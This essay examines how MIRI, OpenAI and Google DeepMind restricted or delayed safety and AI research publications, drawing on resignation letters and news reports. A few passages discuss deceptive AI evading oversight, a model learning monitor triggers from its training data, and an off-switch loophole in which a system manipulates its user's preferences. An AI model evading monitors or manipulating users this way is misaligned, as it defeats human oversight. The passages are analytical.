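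MIRI described many ideas near alignment as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless". A reviewer who adopted that standard could refuse almost any good theory paper, because nobody can prove that an idea will never be useful for capabilities.

### Legal and reputational harm

Here the harm falls mainly on the company, which may be embarrassed or sued even if publication benefits the rest of the world. Bostrom's 2011 list also includes embarrassment.

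A lemma is unlikely to cause a scandal, although a journalist could probably turn one into an embarrassing headline, such as "Google researcher proves off switches can fail". The conceptual post is the riskiest of the three examples for the company. If an employee writes that a patient, deceptive system would defeat every current method of oversight, a lawyer may quote the sentence years later as evidence that the company knew of the danger. The MONA paper is less awkward because it presents a remedy for cheating along with the problem.

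Shah described Google as "very paranoid" about commitments, and about anything it says it is doing. The company asks itself whether it is really ready to continue, and he thinks this makes its statements easier to trust than those of OpenAI or Anthropic. That caution is sensible for a promise, but a theorist often publishes a conjecture because she doesn't know whether it is true and hopes that a reader will find out. If her reviewers treat the conjecture as a company statement, they will ask her to be certain of it before she publishes it.

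A disclaimer solves part of the problem. Shah began the interview by saying that his opinions were his own and did not represent Google or Google DeepMind. A lawyer could still quote him, but would find it harder to present a researcher's guess as his employer's view.

### AI systems that learn about their safeguards

The fifth reason, a newer one, is that AI safety papers and forum posts can end up in pretraining data, the enormous body of text that a language model first learns to predict. Shah told 80,000 Hours that two or three years earlier, people had liked the idea of adding more of this writing so that models would get better at helping with alignment research. He said opinion had since nearly reversed, and that he and others would now rather filter the writing out. One of his reasons was that a model trained on less text about malicious AI is less likely to learn that character and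 adopt it later, after poor training or an unlucky prompt. The other was that a misaligned model can evade its developers' safeguards more easily if it has learned about them in detail.

Shah cited no experiment for either reason, and he didn't say that Google DeepMind filters its data in this way. His remarks are the opinion of a well-placed expert. If he is right, the first reason applies most strongly to the conceptual post, because it describes the sort of character that a developer would not want a model to imitate, while a proof about expected values describes no character.

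The second count depends on whether a safeguard needs secrecy to work. Google DeepMind plans to have monitors read a model's written reasoning and flag suspicious actions for people to examine. A list of what triggers the monitor would help a model evade it. MONA removes a reward for cheating during training, so a model probably gains little from knowing about it. A theorem that covers every possible strategy also covers the strategies of a system with access to the theorem. The 2023 debate result, for instance, allows the dishonest side unlimited computing power. Cryptographers similarly expect a cipher to stay secure when its method is public, as long as the key is secret.

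The off-switch researcher's negative result is more delicate because it points out a loophole, which is to change what the user wants. A system capable of using that loophole could probably find it unaided, but that isn't certain.

A company can publish an essay and still filter it out of its own training data. The protection is incomplete, because news stories and comments repeat the essay's content, other developers may not filter it, and a model with web access can look it up. But filtering leaves the essay available to readers, and Shah said in the same interview that he wanted to continue publishing papers. He brought up the change of opinion to warn companies against committing to a fixed course of action. It is an equally good reason to avoid a permanent rule of withholding safety writing because of what models might learn from it.

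### One careless publisher or one cautious reviewer

Even when a reason for secrecy is sound, people make mistakes in applying it, and the number of people who can decide alone affects which mistakes they make. Suppose five researchers working separately find the same dangerous result. All are careful and well-meaning, and each will publish only if she judges the result harmless, but each has an independent 10% chance of judging wrongly. Any one of them can publish alone, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic of the five. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 0.59, so the result is published about 41% of the time.

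Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They argued that people in this position should be less ready to act on their own judgement alone. This is a good argument for some form of review.

Inside a company, the opposite problem can occur. If five reviewers can each veto a paper, the most pessimistic one decides. If each reviewer independently objects to a harmless paper 10% of the time, the probability that all five approve it is again 0.59, so the company blocks 41% of its harmless papers. An arrangement like Google's chain of approvals carries this risk.

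More vetoes catch more harmful papers, but whether that is worth the drawbacks depends on how common such papers are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 papers are harmful and each reviewer recognises a harmful paper half the time.

| Rule | Harmless papers blocked (of 980) | Harmful papers blocked (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 98 | 10 |
| Five reviewers, one objection blocks | 401 | 19 |
| Five reviewers, two objections block | 80 | 16 |

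Replacing one reviewer with five who can each veto a paper stops about nine more harmful papers and about 300 more harmless ones. Requiring two objections stops more harmful papers and fewer harmless ones than a single reviewer does. An estimate of 20 harmful papers in 1,000 is probably too high for alignment theory, and a lower figure would make the case for vetoes even weaker.

These figures are illustrative, and no company has released real ones. They also depend on the reviewers making mistakes independently. If all five made the same mistakes, they would block only 10% of harmless papers, the same as one reviewer. Five colleagues who apply the same guideline may come close to that. The mistakes of a lawyer, a press officer and a product manager who each look for a different danger will be much closer to independent, so adding departments to a review may block more harmless papers than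 adding people from a single department.

### MIRI's secret research

MIRI is a useful case because it had no product to protect, and its leaders chose secrecy for their own research on the merits as they saw them. Since 2014 much of MIRI's work had been alignment theory in the strict sense. In 2017 it began a project that mixed theory with programming, so the evidence from this project is only partly about theory. The project aimed to find new foundations for optimisation, transparent from the outset, as an alternative to gradient descent, the gradual numerical adjustment that produces today's AI models.

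In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit for safety. Someone now had to make a case for publishing a result, whereas ordinary publication review lets a paper out unless someone objects.

Of the five usual reasons, only capability spillover played a large part. MIRI's other reasons were about doing research faster. Nate Soares, who led MIRI and signed the announcement, believed its insights were still too confused to be much use to outsiders. He compared them to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which held hundreds of pages of observations that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Explaining half-formed ideas to the public took time that researchers could spend improving them.

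MIRI also had a psychological reason for secrecy. Its researchers reported that they shied away from ideas whose effect on AI capability they hadn't yet thought through. They said they could think more freely once MIRI set up closed retreats and rooms where everyone understood that ideas would stay private. Secrecy towards outsiders was supposed to let them share an idea with colleagues before worrying about its dangers.

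MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit and assess researchers, raise funds and get useful criticism from elsewhere. It acknowledged that collaboration with outside researchers on the same problems would also suffer, and called that "a real cost". On balance, it still predicted a significant gain in speed.

### What became of the project

Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort, partly because they felt they were moving too slowly. Soares couldn't say whether they had carried out the idea badly, the subject was too difficult or the underlying theory was flawed, and he did not list secrecy among the possible causes.

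He may well have been right to leave it out. Most attempts to find new foundations fail, whether in public or in private, and there was no open version of the project to compare with the secret one. But outside critics are good at finding flaws in an underlying theory, and MIRI had given up much of their help. The failure is only weak evidence against the prediction that secrecy would significantly speed up the work, since progress might have been even slower without it.

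MIRI's policy of non-disclosure by default did not obviously hurt its fundraising, which had been one of the expected problems. In 2020 MIRI received $4.38 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, as well as smaller grants, and had enough support to skip its usual winter fundraiser. It also continued to publish some alignment theory. MIRI considered its most interesting public work that year to be Cartesian frames, a new mathematical description of agents and their surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where every hypothesis under consideration may be wrong. However, it cautioned that its public work was not representative of the rest of its research.

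### Life inside the secrecy

Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, so her account in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) covers the secrecy that preceded the 2018 announcement. (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation with close ties to MIRI.) She wrote that managers told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because anyone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Researchers were to talk instead to an executive, who would connect people with similar projects.

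If Taylor's account is accurate, this rule worked against the best argument for MIRI's later policy, which was that secrecy from outsiders would let colleagues talk freely with each other. She describes a rule that restricted talk among the colleagues themselves. That could do considerable harm even in a small group. Twelve researchers form 66 possible pairs, and under this rule one executive has to notice which of them ought to talk. There is a case for such barriers because any single person may leak, which is why armies and intelligence services routinely restrict people to what they need to know. MIRI may have relaxed the rule by the time it announced its policy, but Taylor can't say whether it did.

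Taylor also wrote that people discouraged her from publishing a blog post on when advanced AI might arrive, arguing that open discussion would make it arrive sooner. They were applying the spillover argument to a forecast that contained no algorithm.

Taylor's most general criticism, made in a December follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021), was that the secrecy concealed the information people needed to judge whether the secrecy was necessary. For example, she recalled Soares telling her that the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already available. He would not explain how they might fit together, because that would be dangerous, and encouraged her to work it out herself. She could not check whether there was a dangerous secret at all. Soares later answered that he had not meant to call the claim very likely. Taylor accepted the correction but thought her reading at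 the time had been reasonable.

Taylor had a psychotic break in October 2017 and regards MIRI's secrecy as one of several contributing causes. People who knew the community disputed this. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that her first post left out the influence of a social circle that was hostile to MIRI and encouraged drug use, though he admitted that he lacked hard evidence for all of his points. Taylor responded that she had begun taking psychedelics before she talked much with the man at the centre of that circle, and that only a small minority of the influences on her psychosis came from him. An exchange of posts can't settle what caused her illness, but her description of the working rules doesn't depend on the answer.

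Soares, Taylor's former manager, wrote that he believed she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but that he felt misunderstood in several places. His main example was a plan for averting disaster, which he had offered as his best concrete idea and she had presented as something MIRI had to do. He did not address the instruction that researchers should not ask about each other's work, so the only evidence for it here is Taylor's account.

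### From a nonprofit to a company

MIRI's choice of secrecy shows that theorists with nothing to sell can sincerely regard their own work as too risky to publish freely. They expected to lose recruits and criticism as a result, and they chose secrecy anyway. So when a company refuses to release a theory paper because of capability spillover, outsiders shouldn't assume that the stated reason is an excuse. They should give it less weight than MIRI's, though, because a company often has a commercial interest in silence as well, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart.

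MIRI's rules also differed from a company's. Its research leaders set the policy for a project they understood and had partly invented, and they hoped to develop a whole theory in private and release it once it was clear enough to be useful. A company that refuses a single theory paper may have no such plan, and the person who refuses it may be a lawyer or a manager who has never written a proof. MIRI valued privacy because it gave researchers the freedom to be confused for a while, but that freedom is little help to an author who has finished her paper and wants to know whether it is right.

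We also can't estimate from MIRI's experience how much company rules slow theory down. MIRI is one small organisation with one failed project, and nobody knows how that project would have gone in the open. But if it had failed in public, other theorists could have examined the work and judged for themselves which of Soares's three explanations was correct. Similarly, when a company refuses to let a paper be published and the idea in it was a dead end, the next person to have that idea will have to rediscover that it doesn't work.

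## How did OpenAI's publication rules change?

In the spring of 2018, some months before MIRI made non-disclosure its default, OpenAI first said that it expected to publish less. The statement appeared in the OpenAI Charter, a short document of principles. Jack Clark (2018), who then worked at OpenAI, gave Congress a copy with his testimony of 18 April and described the Charter as recently published.

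At the time, OpenAI was publishing most of its AI research. It wrote in the charter that it expected that "safety and security concerns" would reduce its "traditional publishing" and that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. It did not mention competition as a reason to publish less.

Alignment theory ordinarily counts as safety research, so the charter gives theorists some reason to expect more openness over time. The reason is fairly weak, because the clause is a forecast and doesn't commit OpenAI to releasing anything. Elsewhere in the charter, OpenAI does commit to "driving the broad adoption" of research that makes AGI safe, which is hard to do if nobody outside the company has read the research.

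The founders had never promised to publish everything. Co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in January 2016 that everything except the mission was a tactic, and that being quite open was the tactic with the best results at that point. So publishing less would not in itself contradict OpenAI's original commitments. Later decisions can still be judged against the charter. Withholding details of a powerful model because it is dangerous fits the charter, but withholding safety or policy research, or withholding anything for commercial reasons, is much harder to reconcile with it.

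### GPT-2 in four stages

The first test came within a year, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019). OpenAI had trained this language model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. OpenAI released only a much smaller version and withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights (the final values of its parameters). It still published a technical paper about the model the same day.

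OpenAI said it was concerned that people might use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others, or produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts in bulk. In the announcement, it quoted the charter's publishing clause and suggested that this might be an early case of the concerns the charter had predicted. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that some other researchers could build the same thing, but hoped that fewer organisations would do so at first and that everyone would have more time to discuss the consequences.

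In May, OpenAI turned this into a plan for staged release.

| 2019 | Largest version released | What OpenAI reported at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The full model wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model of similar ability |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2 |
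| November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

Between stages, OpenAI let outside partners study the larger models before releasing them to the public. A group at Cornell University tested whether readers believed the text. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one set of readers had found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. People had selected some of the better samples beforehand, as a propagandist would, so the figure doesn't describe the model's typical output.

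When the Cornell team later compared the model sizes, readers gave the 355-million version an average credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The first doubling in size added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. OpenAI gave the small second gain as one reason it was more willing to release the full model in November. This is the best example of what staged release can do, because comparing the models already released with the one still held back informed the final decision.

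Other findings were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 further on four extremist ideologies and got them to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which is too low a rate to be reliable when few articles are machine-written. Suppose 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and a detector is right about 95% of each kind. It catches 95 of the machine-written articles but also flags 495 of the other 9,900, so people wrote about five of every six articles it flags. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

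It's hard to say how much harm the nine-month staged release prevented. The absence of known misuse could mean that the caution worked, that the smaller models weren't worth misusing, or that nobody noticed the misuse. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The last stage probably prevented very little harm, because other developers had released larger language models by then. OpenAI kept to its plan anyway, to give later developers a complete example to follow.

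### Why a proof has no smaller version

According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of ways to release AI systems, developers should use the time between stages to watch for malicious use and research possible harms, and substantial research of this kind takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Staged release also fails if the later stages leak. In 2022 the company Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

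If reviewers applied this to the imaginary theorist who proved that the off-switch guarantee fails once a machine can influence what its user wants, they might let her publish the statement of the theorem first and the proof six months later. But the statement already reveals the loophole, so the first stage would release nearly all of whatever hazard the paper contains while holding back the proof, which readers need to check the result.

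She could publish a special case instead, perhaps one with a single user and two possible actions. A competent reader might generalise it in an afternoon by reasoning alone. GPT-2 was different because getting from the 124-million-parameter version to the full model took data, computing power and engineers.

Reviewers would also have nothing to watch between the stages. OpenAI could look for spam and ask readers whether they believed a fake article, but nobody can monitor what people do with a lemma. Capability spillover might take ten years to appear, so after six months the reviewers would know about as much as they did at the start. A delay makes sense only if somebody uses it for something specific, such as fixing a product that relies on the broken guarantee.

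The other half of OpenAI's 2019 plan, sharing unreleased models with chosen partners, would suit theory better. OpenAI published the legal agreement it used so that other developers could copy it, and a company could send a worrying proof to a few outside theorists on similar terms. OpenAI found conversations with other organisations awkward in 2019 because they involved talking candidly about proprietary systems and because it often wasn't clear whom to contact. A proof about an idealised machine would avoid the first difficulty, but probably not the second.

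### OpenAI's second thoughts about GPT-2

In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* reinterpreted the GPT-2 episode. It says the company used to picture AGI as a sudden jump from toy problems to world-changing systems. If AGI arrives that way, developers can only practice for it by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. The company now expected gradual progress, and it thought developers would learn to make the next system safe by putting the current one into use and studying the results, which it calls iterative deployment.

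The wording seems to have changed after publication. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a version that calls the caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power, which sounds more like an admission of error. That version also lacks the word "initially" in the statement that OpenAI didn't release GPT-2.

Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI a few months earlier, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He argued that the GPT-2 release was an early case of iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at every step. He also said that none of the caution had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. Brundage had co-authored the February 2019 announcement and was the first-named author of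 the May update, so he had first-hand knowledge but was also defending his own work.

The documents from 2019 mostly support him. Spam and fake news are harms from the model itself that don't depend on how AGI arrives. In May 2019, OpenAI based its next release decision on how easily people could use the model, how soon others would replicate it and whether anyone was already misusing it. But OpenAI's later account also has some support. OpenAI wanted practice for the future, and it said in November that it hoped the test case would help developers of more powerful models.

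Brundage was more worried about the lesson OpenAI might draw. He thought the post set up a burden of proof under which a company keeps shipping products unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI didn't respond to Nolan's request for comment.

That dispute is about releasing models. Another passage in the post is more relevant to alignment theory, although it isn't about publication. OpenAI wrote that it learns about safety from iterative deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, took this to mean that the company would rely on testing and not on "math proving that the system is safe". He found it strange to give up a tool voluntarily.

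Trager's reading is a little strong, because OpenAI included the word "just" and said that future AI might make formal verification, the mathematical checking of a system against a specification, practical. But a company that expects to learn about safety mainly from its products probably has less reason to employ theorists, whatever its reviewers allow. In the same post, OpenAI listed publishing safety research, open to outside criticism and peer review, among its practices. Seven years on, it still publicly endorsed the part of the charter's publishing clause that mattered most to theorists.

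### What the GPT-4 report left out

By 2023, OpenAI was publishing far less about its most capable models. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) introduced a model that scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated American bar exam. Beyond a short outline, the report gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method. The outline described GPT-4 as a Transformer that OpenAI first trained to predict text, using public and licensed data, and then adjusted with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

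OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models. The charter had predicted the safety reason, while the competitive one appeared to be commercial.

Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and co-founder, defended the decision on both grounds. Fortune (2023) quotes him on OpenAI's earlier openness: "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." His reason was that AI would eventually become extraordinarily powerful. Vice reports that in the same interview, with The Verge, he also said GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to build and that many others wanted to do the same.

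Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted. Rivals would be interested in the number of parameters, but spammers would have little use for it, which suggests that competition mattered a good deal. But Bostrom's argument about racing implies that helping rivals catch up can itself be a safety problem, and a company can sincerely believe this while also profiting from it.

The report gives an example of publishing a result without revealing a secret. OpenAI wanted to show that it could predict GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. It measured each small model's loss, L (roughly how badly the model predicts the next word), and the computing power used to train it, C. It then fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where b is negative and c is the loss that would remain no matter how much computing power was added. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss very accurately.

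On the published graph, however, the horizontal axis shows computing power as a fraction of what GPT-4 used. If x is that fraction and k is GPT-4's true total, then C = kx and the curve becomes L = (ak^b)x^b + c. A reader can estimate b and c from the graph, but not a or k, because these appear only in the combination ak^b and any value of k fits equally well with a suitable a. The graph therefore shows that the method worked without revealing how large the training run was.

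Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, OpenAI reversed what it shared and what it withheld. In 2019 it described GPT-2, down to the 8 million web pages in the training data, but didn't let the public use it. In 2023 it let people use GPT-4 through commercial products but didn't disclose how it had built the model.

Alignment theorists lost less from this than experimenters did, because proving something about off switches or debate doesn't require GPT-4's parameter count. But theorists sometimes need to know whether a theorem's assumptions hold for a real system, and that can depend on training details that OpenAI left out, such as exactly what the human raters rewarded. The report did come with a long account of GPT-4's risks and OpenAI's attempts to reduce them. OpenAI also said it planned to give technical details to more outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against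 the scientific value of openness.

### Brundage's resignation

The evidence so far about OpenAI's rules comes mainly from what the company chose to announce. Brundage's resignation letter of October 2024 gives the account of someone who had both written the rules and worked under them. In more than six years at OpenAI he had risen from researcher on the policy team to leader of its policy research. His last post was senior adviser on "AGI readiness", meaning how well OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI.

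Brundage wrote in the letter that he found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him, and that he hadn't always agreed with OpenAI's position on publication review. He thought it reasonable for companies to have some publishing constraints, and he had helped to write several versions of OpenAI's own, but "for me the constraints have become too much". He didn't describe a refused paper or accuse anyone of suppressing a result, though people sometimes cite the letter as proof that OpenAI censors safety research.

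Publishing was only one of his reasons for leaving. He also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased, when he wrote about the industry, and he felt he had already given OpenAI's executives and board most of the advice he had to give. He couldn't say which reason mattered most. He still recommended OpenAI as a place to work, particularly on safety and security, and hoped to publish another paper with the company.

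Brundage worked on policy, so his letter is evidence about policy research. He wrote that such research is probably better done outside a company more often than safety and security work is. His complaint is still serious, because OpenAI had said in its charter that it expected sharing policy research, along with two other kinds, to become more important. Six years later, its former head of policy research was leaving partly to publish more freely.

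His account also shows how rules could tighten without anyone deciding to suppress a subject. He linked the difficulty to OpenAI's fame. In 2018 few people outside the field would have noticed an OpenAI working paper on regulation. By 2024 a journalist or a government might take the same paper as the company's position, so more people at the company had a reason to check it. Fame should affect theory papers less, since hardly anyone outside the field reads them, but a company that reviews all its papers the same way would still delay them.

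### The economists

Brundage's team broke up when he left, Fortune (2024) reported. Its economic research group moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the other members joined various teams. The most direct accusation that OpenAI had restricted research because of its conclusions came a year later and concerned the economists.

WIRED published the story in December 2025, and other outlets relayed it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, Tom Cunningham, an economist on the team, left in September after growing frustrated with limits on what the team could publish. WIRED's sources said that in a farewell message to colleagues he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one other team member had left in recent months. DigiconAsia's *Economist's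 real reason for resignation from big tech AI firm revealed* (2025) adds that WIRED's account drew on four sources and internal documents, and that one complaint was that studies of which jobs AI might threaten had been scaled back.

Four sources and some documents are better evidence than the account of one disgruntled former employee, but the reports don't establish how many studies OpenAI stopped, or whether reviewers rejected finished papers or managers declined to start new ones. A manager might scale back a study because the data were poor, but if the sources are right about the motive, the problem is more serious than a slow review.

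Selective publication distorts the overall evidence in a way that delay doesn't. For example, ten equally good studies might each measure how AI affects wages in a different occupation. If five find a gain of 2% and five a loss of 2%, the true average is zero. But if a company publishes only the gains, readers see an average gain of 2%. Outside experts could check every published study, find each one accurate, and still not discover that the overall picture is wrong.

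Theorems are less vulnerable to this, because a correct proof stays correct whatever else the company withholds. But a company could publish a proof that its safety scheme works under generous assumptions and withhold a proof that the scheme fails under realistic ones, leaving readers too optimistic about the scheme for much the same reason. Neither Brundage's letter nor the reports about the economists describe such a case.

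Both complaints also come from the same part of OpenAI, since the economic research group had belonged to Brundage's own team until shortly before he left, so they are not independent evidence about the company. One would expect the most trouble in that part, because OpenAI has a direct interest in what governments believe about regulation and unemployment and very little in what they believe about mathematical results. Treating the two cases as typical of alignment theory would probably exaggerate how strictly OpenAI reviewed it.

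### New principles in 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI issued a new statement of principles under its chief executive's name. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) covers what people will be able to do with AI and who will hold power in the future. Euronews (2026) compared the text with the charter and found that OpenAI now put less emphasis on AGI. It also reported that OpenAI had dropped its well-known 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first.

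Altman had argued on his blog earlier that month for "sharing the technology with people broadly", so that no one would have sole control of it. This is a different kind of openness from the charter's, and it doesn't help a theorist whose paper is waiting for approval. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a model and publish almost nothing about how it works, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

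The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, with the publishing clause unchanged. So although OpenAI had moved away from other parts of the charter, it had not openly withdrawn its expectation that sharing safety research would become more important.

This reveals little about how OpenAI would review a theory paper today. OpenAI didn't explain in the charter or the 2025 post who reads a draft, how long reviewers may take, on what grounds they may refuse it, or whether the author can appeal. Brundage mentioned "several iterations" of the internal policy, which means it changed more than once before October 2024. Without the texts, outsiders can't date those changes or tell whether any version treated a proof differently from a policy paper or a description of a new model.

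## How did Google DeepMind's publication rules change?

Employees described Google's rules to reporters in 2020, 2023 and 2025, which makes the rules easier to date than OpenAI's. They were stricter each time, and the main reason for them changed from concern about embarrassment and legal trouble in 2020 to concern about competitors from 2023. The known complaints are about research on the social effects of AI products, security, and large language models. None of the published accounts mentions alignment theory.

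### Sensitive topics

The 2020 rules were Google's, and DeepMind was then a separate laboratory under the same parent company, Alphabet. The rules are part of Google DeepMind's history mainly because Google Brain, which was part of Google, later merged with DeepMind to form it.

Google researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff on "sensitive topics", according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020). These topics included China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles, religion, COVID-19, insurance, location data and bias in Google's own services. A paper showing that a Google service treats one group worse than another mostly hurts Google, whereas a paper on religion might offend readers whoever publishes it. Researchers writing about bias in Google's services had to consult, among others, people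 whose job was to protect the company's reputation.

Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin found Google's explanation on an internal page for research staff, which said that "seemingly inoffensive projects" were increasingly raising "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Reviewers who believe this can't rely on a fixed list for long, because they are worried about papers that look harmless. In at least three cases Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light, according to the copy of the Reuters story in the Malaysian newspaper The Star. That is a small number for a company that publishes hundreds of papers, but there may be others that nobody told reporters about.

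A theorem could have come under these rules because of the example used to illustrate it. The imaginary theorist's off-switch proof is about a machine that can influence what its user wants. The most familiar such machine is a recommender system, which may change people's tastes by showing them more of what they click on, and systems that recommend content were on Google's list. The theorist could have avoided the review by deleting the example and keeping the proof, but then readers would have had more trouble seeing why the proof matters.

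### Papers that had to wait

In February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google's longtime head of AI research, Jeff Dean, told his staff to hold off on sharing their work outside the company. The Washington Post reported this in May, in a story excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Dean had run his department like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019.

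This restriction was much broader than the 2020 list of sensitive topics, which didn't affect most papers. The instruction to hold off applied to every paper until someone made an exception. It isn't clear how strictly managers enforced it or how long it lasted.

If a company releases papers only after the matching product, research that leads to a product can be published once that product is on sale. Competitors can then study the product itself, so the paper reveals less than it would have before. A theorem about an idealised machine has no matching product, so managers have to either exempt theory from the rule or hold it back indefinitely.

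In April 2023 Google merged Brain and DeepMind. Sifted reported doubts about what this would mean for people doing foundational research far from any product, and former employees said it was still unclear. Alignment theory is among the research furthest from a product, but the merged company continued to publish it. Its researchers released their theorem on doubly-efficient debate in November 2023.

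Other staff felt the change more strongly. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a former engineer who said people who joined before 2023 had expected a research laboratory and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

### Carlini's resignation letter

Nicholas Carlini joined Google in 2018 and came from the Brain side of the merger. He published his resignation letter on 5 March 2025, four weeks before the Financial Times made DeepMind's stricter rules widely known. He works on machine-learning security, so the letter is evidence about security research.

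Carlini named the merger as the most important change since he joined. He blamed DeepMind's leadership, not his colleagues or day-to-day managers, whom he called fantastic. But the merger was less than two years old when he wrote that approvals had become harder "over the past several years", so the trend may have started at Google before DeepMind's leaders had any say over his papers.

He disagreed with the leadership about two things. He believed that research on security flaws should be open by default, because the field has a lot to learn and not much time. He also believed that scientists should write papers for other scientists, without "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief" or the promotional language of a press release. His complaint was therefore partly about what reviewers wanted papers to say, similar to the manager's request for a "positive tone" in 2020.

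The part about openness applies less directly to theory, because security researchers break real systems, sometimes their employer's, and a reviewer can reasonably ask whether anyone has fixed the flaw. The part about wording applies to theorists too. A lawyer could easily soften the paragraph explaining what a theorem implies for the company's products, though probably not the theorem itself.

Carlini warned that outsiders couldn't see the problem in his publication record because he had forced his papers through. A small calculation shows how misleading such a record can be. Suppose an author can revise and resubmit refused papers, and each attempt has a 50% chance of approval. Then the rules tighten, and the chance falls to 20%.

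| Author | Papers published under the old rules | Papers published under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up after 2 attempts | 75% | 36% |
| Gives up after 10 attempts | 99.9% | 89% |

The less persistent author loses more than half of her output. The stubborn one loses about a tenth, which hardly shows in a list of publications, though he now needs between four and five attempts per paper on average instead of two. Anyone who judged the new rules by the most prolific authors would conclude that they had changed very little. (The percentages are invented, and nobody has published real ones.)

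Carlini's public letter is a much shortened version of a document he sent to colleagues. He had also given them suggestions for improving the process, but he saw no "compelling public interest" in describing his internal complaints. Readers therefore can't tell whether reviewers refused any of his papers, how long they delayed them or what they asked him to cut, and he didn't mention an embargo.

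He said he was privileged to be able to leave an otherwise fantastic job over something "mildly annoying", and he admitted that Anthropic, his next employer, had given him assurances that others might not get.

### The Financial Times report

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. It cited seven current and former research scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The secondhand accounts don't name the seven, so some of these scientists may already have complained in public.

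The sources described a tougher, more bureaucratic internal review. Researchers now needed several approvals to publish, as *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) also noted, and some papers had to wait six months. Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides* (2025), a summary of the story on his own website, says the embargo could apply to "strategic" papers related to generative AI, which produces text, images or similar content. One researcher still at DeepMind thought the company would be unlikely to release the Transformer paper under the new approach.

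DeepMind reportedly blocked one paper that criticised Gemini's capabilities in comparison with OpenAI's GPT-4, and another that revealed vulnerabilities in ChatGPT. Rivalry with OpenAI would explain blocking the first paper but not the second. Berkowitz suggests that DeepMind may have blocked both to avoid looking combative.

DeepMind answered that when it finds security flaws, it follows responsible disclosure, in which researchers tell the affected company privately and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish. That would be a good reason to delay the ChatGPT paper, but not to block it for good. Without the paper's title or any dates, outsiders can't tell whether DeepMind delayed the paper or blocked it. The practice has no obvious equivalent in theory, since there is no affected company to warn when someone proves that a proposed safety scheme can fail and no company uses that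 scheme.

Some staff complained that they could no longer put the public good first. Scientists are judged by their publications, and the story linked the restrictions to some departures. It also described managers steering computing power towards projects that improve Google's commercial AI. A theorist needs little computing power, so that would hardly affect her. But she needs publications as much as other scientists do, because a proof that nobody outside the company has read won't help her get a university job.

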